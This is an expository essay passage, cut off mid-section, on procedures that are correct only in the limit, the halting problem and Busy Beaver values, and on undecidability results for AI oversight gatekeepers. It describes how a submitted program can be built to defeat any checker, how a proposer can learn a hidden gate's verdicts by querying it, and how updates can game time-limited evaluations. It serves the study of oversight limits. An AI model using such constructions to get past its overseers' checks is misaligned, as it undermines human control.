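# Oversight procedures whose answers are correct only in the limit of more computation

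## What it means to be right only in the limit

A procedure is correct in the limit if its answer may change as it computes, but changes only finitely many times and ends on the right one. A numerical estimate is correct in the limit if it approaches the right value. Unlike an ordinary algorithm, which prints one answer and stops, a procedure that is correct only in the limit keeps running, and nothing in its output marks the final answer as final. Logicians worked out the theory of such procedures in the 1950s and 1960s as part of computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can settle. The theory matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods by which people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. Several proposed methods guarantee a correct verdict given enough computation, but don't signal to the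 supervisor when that point has been reached.

The simplest case is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. One procedure runs the program one step at a time and displays the verdict "never halts". If the program stops, the procedure permanently changes the verdict to "halts". For every program, the verdict is eventually correct and stays correct. It is correct from the start if the program runs forever, but if the program stops at step one million, the verdict is wrong for a million steps and correct from then on.

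Someone watching the display knows that "halts" is final as soon as it appears. But while it shows "never halts", they cannot tell, even after a billion steps, whether the program will run forever or stop on the next one. Procedures like this are one-sided, meaning they can confirm only one of the two answers in finite time.

Reading the code can show that many programs never halt, such as one that just repeats an instruction forever. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no reliable method can identify all such programs. Suppose a rule takes a program's code as input and sometimes outputs "never halts" as a final verdict. We can write a program that applies the rule to its own code and stops as soon as the rule outputs that verdict. The verdict would then be false, because the program has halted. A rule that never outputs this verdict falsely therefore cannot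 output it for this program, so the program runs forever.

### Limit-computable functions

To state this in general, write g(x, s) for the answer that a procedure gives to question x at stage s of its computation. Require g to be total and computable, which means that some program returns a value for every x and every s after a finite time. A function f is limit-computable if such a g exists with

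f(x) = lim g(x, s) as s → ∞, for every x.

When the answers are whole numbers, or "yes" and "no", being right in the limit means that g(x, s) equals f(x) from some stage on.

Two papers set out this idea back to back in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if all the guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the usual notion of a decision procedure by letting the procedure revise its answer any finite number of times and by not requiring that anyone be able to tell when the revisions have ended. He described the questions such a procedure can settle as decidable by "empirical" means. A person who always trusts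 the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

A function is limit-computable if and only if a program with access to a halting oracle can compute it. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports correctly, in one step, whether any given program halts. No ordinary program can decide this for every program, so limit procedures can compute strictly more functions than ordinary programs can. Joseph Shoenfield proved this equivalence, known as the limit lemma, in 1959. According to *In memoriam Joseph R. Shoenfield*, it has since been the fundamental tool for studying the degrees of unsolvability below that of the halting problem.

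The first half of the proof shows that if g converges to f, a halting oracle is enough to compute f. For a question x and a stage s, we write a program that searches the later stages for an answer different from g(x, s) and halts if it finds one. We ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it does, we move on to the next stage and ask again. The answer changes only finitely often, so we eventually reach a stage where the oracle says the program never halts, and the answer at that stage is f(x). The second half starts with a program that computes f using the oracle and builds a g that converges to f. To do this, we replace each oracle reply with the current answer of the step-by-step simulator described above. The original computation of f(x) asks the oracle only finitely many questions, so after enough stages the simulator answers all of them correctly, and from then on the substitute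 computation returns f(x).

The first half shows that a limit procedure reaches the right answer at a finite stage but lacks confirmation that the answer won't change again. The oracle adds only that confirmation.

Even in the limit, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts on all of its infinitely many possible inputs. Such questions require limits nested inside limits, and each further level of nesting allows procedures to answer more questions. Ordinary revision doesn't add this power, however deep it goes. Lu (2026) points out in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent that rewrites its own code a thousand times, including the code that does the rewriting, still computes only computable functions, as long as the whole process ends on every input.

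### Settling times and the missing stopping rule

The settling time of a procedure on question x is the stage after which its answer to x never changes. A modulus is a function m that gives, for each question, a stage by which the answer has settled, so that g(x, s) = f(x) whenever s is at least m(x). This stage may be later than the settling time, so any function larger than a modulus is also a modulus. Every convergent procedure has a modulus because every question has a settling time, but that does not guarantee that a program can compute one.

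Suppose that m, the modulus of g, is computable, where g(x, s) = f(x) for every s ≥ m(x). Then a program can compute f(x) without taking a limit, by computing m(x) and then g(x, m(x)). Both steps finish, and the result is f(x). It follows that if no program computes f, then no procedure that converges to f has a computable modulus.

Lu gives a slightly stronger version, which covers stopping rules that guarantee less than a modulus does. Such a rule halts at a stage where the answer is right, but the answer may change at later stages. If a computable rule did this for every question, f would again be computable, because one could run the rule and read off the answer at the stage where it stops. An undecidable class of questions therefore has no general stopping rule. A practical rule such as "stop once the answer has stood unchanged for a thousand stages" is computable, so it must give a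 wrong answer or fail to stop on some question in the class, though it may still be reliable on a narrower family. Lu also rules out a universal checker that would take any convergent procedure and any question and return a stage after which the answer stays the same. This holds even if every procedure changes its answer at most once, because the halting guess is one of those procedures.

The difficulty can also lie in the procedure rather than in the question. For example, a procedure might answer "yes" about program x only at the exact stage at which x halts, and "no" at every other stage. Its final answer is always "no", which is trivial to compute. Yet a computable modulus for this procedure would give a stage after which x cannot halt, which would solve the halting problem. So the lack of a computable modulus for one procedure does not show that the question is hard. Another procedure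 for the same question may come with a certificate of convergence, which is finite, checkable evidence that the present answer is final or lies within a stated error.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

The best-documented example of settling times comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. The game uses Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. The number of states measures the size of the table. S(n), the Busy Beaver number for n, is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape, excluding machines that never halt.

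S(n) is thus the longest settling time of the halting guess over all n-state machines. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Since no program can decide halting for every machine, no program computes S. No computable function stays above S either, because an overestimate would work just as well.

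Some individual values of S(n) have been proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. A computer can approach S(n) from below by running every n-state machine for longer and longer and recording the longest run that has ended. The record eventually reaches S(n) and stays there, but this can happen long before anyone can prove that the record is final. For five states, a 1983 competition in Dortmund brought the record to 134,467 steps, and Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock raised it to 47,176,870 in 1989. Nobody could prove that this was the final value until 2024. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4) after Radó called the case hopeless, predicted in 1990 that the five-state value would never be proved.

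A very large collection of certificates closed the gap. The collaboration reduced some 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 that needed a verdict. They then wrote programs that take a machine and return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", each specialised in one type of endless behaviour. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) calls these programs deciders. Most of the deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the state, the tape and the position on it) that includes the starting configuration, includes no halting configuration, and cannot be left by following the machine's rules. A machine with such a set runs forever, so the set certifies that the verdict "does not halt" is final. Thirteen machines could not be settled by any decider and needed their own proofs. One of them enters its repeating loop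 only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 apparently chaotic steps. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified the whole proof.

None of this carries over automatically to six states, and S(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the current record, from June 2025, which shows that S(6) exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. That number is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. A proof shows that the record machine halts, but someone who only simulated it step by step would see the false verdict "never halts" for a time that is finite but longer than any computer could last.

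People can also understand a six-state machine's behaviour exactly without knowing whether it halts. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that found rules for eleven six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis. The rules compress many steps into one, and the system proved them correct in the proof checker Lean. It is still unknown whether any of the eleven halts. Their rules resemble those in the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. Researchers call such machines Cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki's editors conclude from an earlier Cryptid, Antihydra, that determining S(6) requires solving a Collatz-like problem.

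### Counting changes of verdict

Even when we can't compute the time of the last change, we may be able to bound the number of changes. Putnam defined a k-trial predicate as a yes-or-no question about each input for which some computable procedure reaches the right answer after changing its verdict at most k times, with the same k for every input. Halting is a 1-trial predicate. "Program A halts and program B never does" is a 2-trial predicate, because the procedure starts at "no", switches to "yes" if A stops while B is still running, and returns to "no" if B stops later.

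Putnam showed that a predicate is k-trial for some k exactly when it can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from finitely many questions of the halting type, where a program can confirm a "yes" in finite time. This class is much smaller than the limit-computable one. For example, it excludes the question of whether an even number of the programs on a list eventually halt. A simulator can answer that question in the limit by starting at "yes" and reversing its verdict each time a program halts. A list of ten programs allows at most ten reversals, but lists can be any length, so no single k covers them all.

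If there is a bound on how many times a procedure can change its answer, we know the answer is final once the procedure has used all of those changes. If it has used fewer, we can't tell from the bound whether or when the answer will change again. The halting guess changes at most once, which is the lowest bound an undecidable question can have, and it still has no computable modulus.

In his paper, Putnam also paired a question with a claim about the stage by which its answer settles, and had the procedure keep the answer from that stage unless a later stage contradicted it. Running the procedure longer exposes a false claim after finitely many stages, but never confirms a true one. Anyone told that a procedure has converged therefore needs support for that claim from something other than more of the same computation.

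### Estimates that have a limit but no error bound

Many assessments produce a number. For these, the modulus takes a slightly different form and gives, for each error size, a stage after which the estimate stays within that error of its limit. Some familiar series let us find such a stage easily. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … converges to π, and the error at any point is smaller than the next term, so the estimate is close enough once the next term is no larger than the allowed error.

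In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed rising sequences of fractions that have a limit but no computable error bound. One version, based on the halting problem, numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and simulates them side by side, giving each more and more steps. A running total starts at zero and increases by 1/2^(k+1) whenever program k halts. The total never falls and cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it has a limit.

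If some program could compute an error bound for the total, we could use it to find a stage at which the total is less than 1/2^(k+1) from its limit. Program k cannot halt after that stage, because its contribution alone would carry the total past the limit. We could therefore tell whether program k ever halts by checking whether it has halted by then. That would solve the halting problem, so no such bound is computable.

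The limit of Specker's total is always at least as large as its current value. This makes the total a sound bound, meaning a bound on an unknown quantity that is true however early we stop the computation. But the total does not show how much it has left to grow. It may stay the same for an enormous time and then jump by an eighth because program 2 has finally stopped, so a long flat stretch in its graph is no evidence that the estimate is close.

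### When the modulus is missing, unknown or too large

People who say they "cannot tell" whether a procedure has converged may mean different things, and what they can do about it depends on which they mean.

No computable modulus exists for the halting guess over all programs or for Specker's total, so faster hardware and better mathematicians will not produce one. The choices are to narrow the class of questions, or to accept a method that sometimes errs or gives no answer.

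The five-state machines have a computable modulus, the constant 47,176,870. Between 1989 and 2024 this constant was in print, but nobody had proved that it was large enough. The six-state machines also have a computable modulus, since S(6) is a definite whole number and some program prints it, but nobody has yet proved that any particular constant is large enough. Research can end this kind of ignorance, as the five-state proof did.

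A known modulus can also be too large to use. Every physical computer has a finite memory, and a program confined to m bits of memory, with no outside input, can be in at most 2^m different configurations. If it has not stopped after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. So 2^m is a modulus, but for a single kilobyte of memory it is a number with 2,467 digits. People sometimes argue that the halting problem has no bearing on real machines because their memory is finite, but a bound this large does not help a supervisor. S(6), if someone found it, would be just as useless as a rule for how long to simulate. A different method that reaches the answer by a shorter route can help, as an individual proof did for the five-state machine that takes more than 10^51 steps to enter its loop.

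### One question and a whole class of questions

Undecidability is a property of classes of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly either by a program that just prints "yes" or by one that just prints "no". This is true of whether a particular machine halts and of whether a particular AI system will ever take a forbidden action. Lu makes the point for every set and every input, and adds that choosing the right one of these programs for each input may require all the information that was missing in the first place. Any finite collection of questions is also decidable, because a table of the correct answers is a program. Blanchard and colleagues have published such a table for the five-state machines, with a verified verdict for each machine in their enumeration.

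People often prove facts about particular programs, and the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule out establishing whether a given program is safe. For example, a known machine with 744 states halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so any proof of the hypothesis also proves that this machine runs forever, which no amount of simulation can show. For a yes-or-no question about a single program, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct, but this offers no reassurance because nothing about the two programs shows which one is correct.

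For a single question, then, the obstacle is the lack of a proof, which can be as hard to overcome as undecidability. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that lists the consequences of ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove that it does. S(748) is as definite a number as S(5), but its value cannot be proved from those axioms. Later constructions lower the number of states to 636 and then 432, though the 432-state machine had not yet been verified when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough.

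## Searching for a proof that a program is safe

The gap between what is true of a program and what anyone can prove about it becomes a practical problem when someone must approve the program before it runs. Suppose an AI system submits programs to a gatekeeper, which can read each program's code and simulate it for as long as it likes. The rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden action, such as deleting the backups. Write B(p, t) for the statement that program p performs the action within its first t steps. Then

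p is safe if and only if B(p, t) is false for every t.

Simulation determines B(p, t) for any particular t. If p is unsafe, a long enough simulation reaches the violation, which anyone can check by running p that far, but if p is safe, simulation shows only that no violation has happened yet. A gatekeeper that displays "safe" until it finds a violation is therefore guessing in the same way as in the halting problem. It changes its verdict at most once and is correct in the limit. The stakes are higher here, because a program allowed to run on a provisional "safe" may do damage before the verdict changes.

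To approve a program for good, the gatekeeper needs a proof. Fix a formal system that proves only true statements about programs and whose proofs a computer can check. The gatekeeper can then alternate between the two searches, simulating one more step of the program and checking one more candidate proof that it is safe. There are three possible outcomes:

- The simulation reaches the forbidden action, and the gatekeeper rejects the program.
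- The search finds a proof of safety, and the gatekeeper approves the program.
- Neither search ever succeeds, and the gatekeeper never answers.

Only safe programs can have the third outcome, an endless run, because the simulation detects every unsafe program. The gatekeeper can't use this fact because it can never determine that a run is endless.

Such a program can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. People have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, so any simulation short enough to run in practice will show no violation.

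### Why some safe programs have no proof

For some programs, neither search ever finishes. Given any program M, we can build a new one that simulates M without any visible effect and performs the forbidden action if M halts. The new program is safe exactly when M never halts. If at least one search finished for every program, running both would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

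Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide for all programs whether they have it. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the code is under a hundred lines long. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI by treating alignment as a property of a system's outputs, which a computable judge function accepts or rejects.

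Rice's theorem leaves open which of the two answers a gatekeeper can confirm. Pérez-Acle proves a rule for this that covers any requirement about visible behaviour. The rule depends on which side of the requirement, compliant or non-compliant, contains the silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible. No procedure can confirm all the programs on that side and no others, because a program that has been silent so far may be simulating some program M, and may start to behave like a program from the other side if M halts. The silent program complies with "never delete the backups", so no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply with that requirement and no others.

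The argument also gives a specific safe program that a given checker misses. Let q be a program that searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. (A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows a program to use its own code in this way.) If such a proof existed, q would find it and perform the action, so the checker would have approved an unsafe program. If the checker never approves an unsafe program, then q searches forever and never performs the action. It is therefore safe, but there is no proof of its safety that the checker would accept. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The program q is only a fixed amount longer than the checker's code. In Pérez-Acle's demonstration with four simple checkers, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, q was between 938 and 949 characters longer than the checker.

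Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this argument and conclude that q is safe. They could add "the checker never approves an unsafe program" to the axioms, and the enlarged system would prove that q is safe. But the checker for the enlarged system fails to approve a new safe program built in the same way, so no finite number of such additions is enough to prove every safe program safe.

### Answering every request

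A gatekeeper may also want a program to do something, for example to answer every request it receives, however long that takes. Write A(p, n, t) for the statement that p has answered request n within t steps. Then

p is responsive if and only if, for every n, there is a t such that A(p, n, t) is true.

Safety needed only "for every", but the requirement that the program answer every request has "there is" nested inside "for every": for every request, there is a step at which the program answers it. So even a procedure that may revise its verdicts cannot decide whether the requirement holds, just as it cannot decide whether a program halts on every input. The obvious procedure works through the requests in order, showing "no" while it waits for an answer and switching to "yes" when one arrives. If some request never gets an answer, the procedure settles on "no", which is correct. But if the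 program answers every request, the procedure switches between "no" and "yes" forever.

No procedure can settle on the right verdict for every program when the question is whether the program answers every request. Suppose a procedure g could, giving a verdict g(p, s) on program p at each stage s. We can then build a program r that responds to request n by computing g's verdicts on r itself at stages n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and answers the request once it finds a "no". If g settles on "no" for r, then r finds a "no" for every request and answers them all, so the verdict is wrong. If g settles on "yes" from stage N onwards, r never answers request N or any later one, so the verdict is wrong again.

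If g worked, p would be responsive exactly when there is a stage S such that, for every later stage, g outputs "yes". But the program r shows that responsiveness cannot be written in this form, with "there is" before "for every". By the limit lemma, a halting oracle would not be enough either. The oracle could determine whether any single request will get an answer, but there are infinitely many requests to check. Pérez-Acle proves the same result by a longer route, and shows that a second oracle, for the halting problem of programs that use the first, would be enough to decide whether p is responsive.

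One of Pérez-Acle's requirements, that a program must not reveal a secret, is a prohibition, but it is exactly as hard to check as responsiveness. It requires the program to publish the same full sequence of values for either of two possible secrets. If the two runs publish different values in the same position, the program has certainly leaked the secret. If one run has published a value and the other has published nothing, the second run may have stopped or may only be slow. In general, therefore, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed.

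Adding a deadline makes responsiveness easier to judge. A program fails the requirement "answers every request within a million steps" as soon as one request goes unanswered for that long, so simulation can find any violation, and the question becomes one-sided like safety. The deadline also rules out programs that are slow but otherwise fine, though this doesn't matter for most services.

### What a time limit changes

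The gatekeeper could also stop every program after T steps. Whether a program performs the forbidden action within that time is then decidable, because the gatekeeper can simulate all T steps. The remaining question is whether it could answer sooner by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can do this for every program and always be right. For any gatekeeper, there is a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted", and stops without doing anything if the verdict is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever the program has enough time to compute it and act on it. A gatekeeper that simulates all T steps avoids this problem, because the program runs out of time before it can compute the verdict. The program then doesn't perform the forbidden action within the limit, so "permitted" is correct.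 The proof is correct, and it shows that an always-correct gatekeeper must run for close to T steps on this program, up to a constant factor that depends on the gatekeeper and on how efficiently one program can simulate another.

He also ran the contest, with eight gatekeepers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were each wrong about their own opponent at every limit. They included one that simulated half the run, one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the text, and one that flipped a coin.

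Hiding the gatekeeper's code makes such a program harder to write. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a similar gate that decides whether an AI system should accept a proposed update to itself. They point out that secrecy protects against a particular attacker but leaves the guarantee false, because the program that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate's verdicts by querying it repeatedly. Making the gate random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, because a deterministic program could compute the probability of each verdict and choose the more likely one.

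Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. An 8-step simulation wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but simulations of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs whose true status his labelling methods could not establish, and any very late violations would be among those. Also, nobody designed these programs to deceive, and a gatekeeper for a capable AI system cannot assume the same of the programs it checks.

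A time limit also prevents the gatekeeper from detecting anything a program would do after the limit, even when no one is trying to exploit this. Moser and colleagues start with a program that can solve all of 2k tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. They then construct a series of updates, each of which makes the program fast on one more task but causes it to fail on another. The gatekeeper accepts every update because the score under the time limit rises from 0 to k, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time falls from 2k to k. They suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the loss.

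As with halting, simulating a program with m bits of memory for 2^m steps settles whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle says that an always-correct checker needs about that many steps, but his proof does not establish this. The program that defeats a fast checker has short code, but it has to run the checker, which may take more than m bits of memory. The paper's bound on memory does hold. A checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges, less an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code.

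A deployed language model, taken by itself, is a finite system. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to such models because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision. The obstacle is that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. She also argues that no fast and sound verifier can approve every aligned system, because it can test only finitely many inputs. That proof covers only verifiers that query the system and look at its answers. Her own example is a classifier that outputs 1 above a certain threshold, and a verifier that read the threshold from the parameters would need no queries.

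### Oversight over an unbounded horizon

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks what oversight can guarantee about an AI agent that an attacker may have modified. He wants to verify that the agent is corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it and shut it down. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. To prove this, he constructs an agent that stays idle while it simulates some program and violates corrigibility if that program halts.

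He then extends the result to scalable oversight protocols, including several forms of debate between AI systems and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems that work on parts of it. He classifies each protocol by how hard its transcripts are to check, and finds that checking them is never harder than solving the halting problem. He concludes that no such protocol can certify safety over an unbounded horizon.

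The conclusion is right as a statement about all agents, but the extended theorem is weaker than it seems because it concerns agents that can consult the same oracle as the overseer. An overseer with a real halting oracle could decide whether an ordinary agent ever misbehaves, so the theorem shows only that giving both sides the same extra power doesn't help the overseer. Protocols that people can run have no such oracle, and the simpler first result already establishes the limit for them. Nayebi also puts the set of misbehaving agents at the wrong level of the hierarchy of undecidable problems, because the formula in his proof describes the agents that never misbehave. The set is undecidable either way. These results don't prevent a protocol from certifying particular agents or catching an agent that does misbehave.

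Nayebi instead proposes checking only a finite number of interaction steps, H. He claims that a randomised test can then quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, without revealing private details of the agent. The test runs many simulations and declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter. This distinguishes agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave in most runs, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would normally pass.

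A small change to the test would not fix this. An agent could draw a random candidate solution to a hard logical puzzle and misbehave only if the solution is correct. Its violation probability is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast test for whether that probability is zero would also quickly show whether such puzzles have solutions, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Over a finite horizon, safety is decidable because the overseer can try every combination of the agent's random choices, but this takes exponential time in the worst case. If neither the agent nor its environment makes random choices, one simulation of H steps is enough.

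### Accepting only programs that halt or carry proofs

The impossibility results concern gatekeepers that must judge arbitrary programs. An engineer can instead accept only programs built to be checkable. Melo and colleagues propose doing this for AI by building systems from components already proved safe, combining them in ways that preserve safety, and requiring every system to halt.

Even if every submitted program is certain to halt, a gatekeeper can't always decide whether one will ever output a forbidden 1. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that takes a number n, simulates some machine M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would require deciding whether M ever halts. The check is possible in Melo and colleagues' main example because the inputs also have a fixed length of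 L bits, which leaves 2^L cases to try. For an input of 40 characters, at eight bits each, that is about 10^96 cases. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a check settles one finite system at a time and doesn't guarantee what a self-modifying system will become next. This objection stands, although the paper also wrongly claims that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, which is normally stated in first-order logic.

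Melo and colleagues also suggest a method that takes less computation, which is to run the judge function on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works whenever both the system and the judge halt. Because the method changes what the program does, the gatekeeper no longer has to predict anything. The hard part is then writing a judge function that captures what people want.

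Another option, called proof-carrying code, is to require every program to come with a proof of its safety, which the gatekeeper only has to check. Such a gatekeeper always answers and never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only finitely many, adding those by hand to the list of programs it approves would give a way to confirm every safe program, which is impossible. Moser and colleagues reach the same conclusion for self-improving systems that accept an update only with a proof that it is an improvement.

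How much this matters depends on which safe programs the gatekeeper rejects. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on small finite models, where the exact answer is known. The rule approves a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It approved 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods reject far fewer safe programs, at least when the programs are tiny. His sound methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in one simple language.

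There is more practical experience with eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Before a program runs, a verifier must either prove that it uses memory safely and always terminates, or reject it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports on 72 code changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made because the verifier had rejected safe programs. In 27 of them, the developers split a large program into smaller ones. The verdict can also depend on details unrelated to safety. Many programs pass only when compiled with a certain optimisation setting, and *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example of correct source code that fails because, without optimisation, the compiler translates it into a form the verifier can't follow.

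We can't calculate a rejection rate from these 72 cases because nobody counted the programs that passed the first time. In these cases, rejection usually meant extra work, because developers could rewrite the program until the verifier accepted it. Some of that work comes from the crudeness of the verifier's analysis. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes an improved verifier that accepts five safe test programs that the standard one rejects because of code that can never run. The two verifiers gave identical verdicts on 5,563 existing test configurations.

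Proofs can further reduce the number of safe programs that are rejected. According to *Keel* (2026), two projects that let programs carry proofs to the eBPF verifier have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. But formalising the kernel's proof checkers for *Keel* revealed 13 previously unknown bugs, some of which could let unsafe programs through. A proof is a certificate only if the checker is correct, so the checker should be small and verified.

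The eBPF verifier has the advantage of precise requirements. "Never reads outside its own memory" can be stated in terms of code, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of "never harms anyone". When the wording can be chosen, Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that can be confirmed from a finite record, such as "calls the audit function before writing anything". Once a program has done this, nothing it does later can undo its compliance. A gatekeeper can confirm such a requirement, though it may be weaker than the one people care about.

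### What AI provers change

In 2026 AI systems can find many proofs faster than people can. This shortens a gatekeeper's wait for any safe program that has a proof. It also makes proof-carrying code more practical, since the AI system that writes a program can also be asked to prove it safe. The gatekeeper doesn't need to trust that system or understand how it found the proof, because the checker verifies the proof independently.

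A faster prover doesn't enlarge the set of programs that have proofs. The program q described earlier defeats a checker because of which proofs the checker accepts, regardless of who searches for them or how. A prover could propose stronger axioms that would allow proofs for more programs, but the checker can't confirm that the new axioms are true, so someone has to decide whether to trust them.

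A gatekeeper also cannot work out in general when to stop waiting. Suppose it could compute, from the code of any program p, a length L(p) such that if p has a safety proof, it has one no longer than L(p). Then we could write a program q that computes L(q), checks every proof up to that length, performs the forbidden action if it finds a proof that q is safe, and otherwise stops. If the proof system proves only true statements, q finds no such proof and stops, so it is safe. The record of its run is then a proof that q is safe, but every such proof must be longer than L(q), which contradicts the definition of L. So no such L is computable.

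If a strong prover searches for a month without finding a proof that a program is safe, the gatekeeper has no proof that the program is dangerous and no proof that a longer search would fail. The failure may still be evidence of danger if the prover usually succeeds within an hour on safe programs of the same kind. To use that evidence, the gatekeeper needs a way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

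## Logical induction and other ideal reasoners

Ordinary probability theory cannot supply those probabilities, because it does not allow doubt about the logical consequences of what one already believes. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be equally certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof is. A provable safety claim would therefore get probability 1 before anyone had found a proof.

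*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence and revises these probabilities day by day.

### A market in mathematical sentences

The procedure works like a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the market posts a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ, and this price serves as the probability of φ. A theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of some fixed axioms, such as the Peano axioms for whole numbers, and adds each theorem it finds to a public list.

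A trader is a program that outputs an order each day to buy or sell shares at the posted prices. Its computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Most sentences have no proof yet, so we value a trader's holdings separately in each plausible world, meaning each way of labelling sentences "true" or "false" that the current list of theorems does not rule out. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploits the market.

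Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader will have risked at most $50. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the list contains "φ or ψ", and the market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair pays at least $1 in every plausible world. The criterion therefore requires prices to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences, even sentences that nobody will ever prove.

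### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion by constructing one. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
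3. It adds the orders together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The result behaves like one big trader that can never lose more than $2. (Budgets above a certain size make no difference on a given day, so the sum is finite.)
4. It searches for prices at which the big trader's order for that day would gain at most 1/2^n dollars in any world.

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because orders and prices depend on each other. A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence whenever it cost less than 50 cents, and sold it otherwise, would profit at every possible price. The rules exclude such a trader by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

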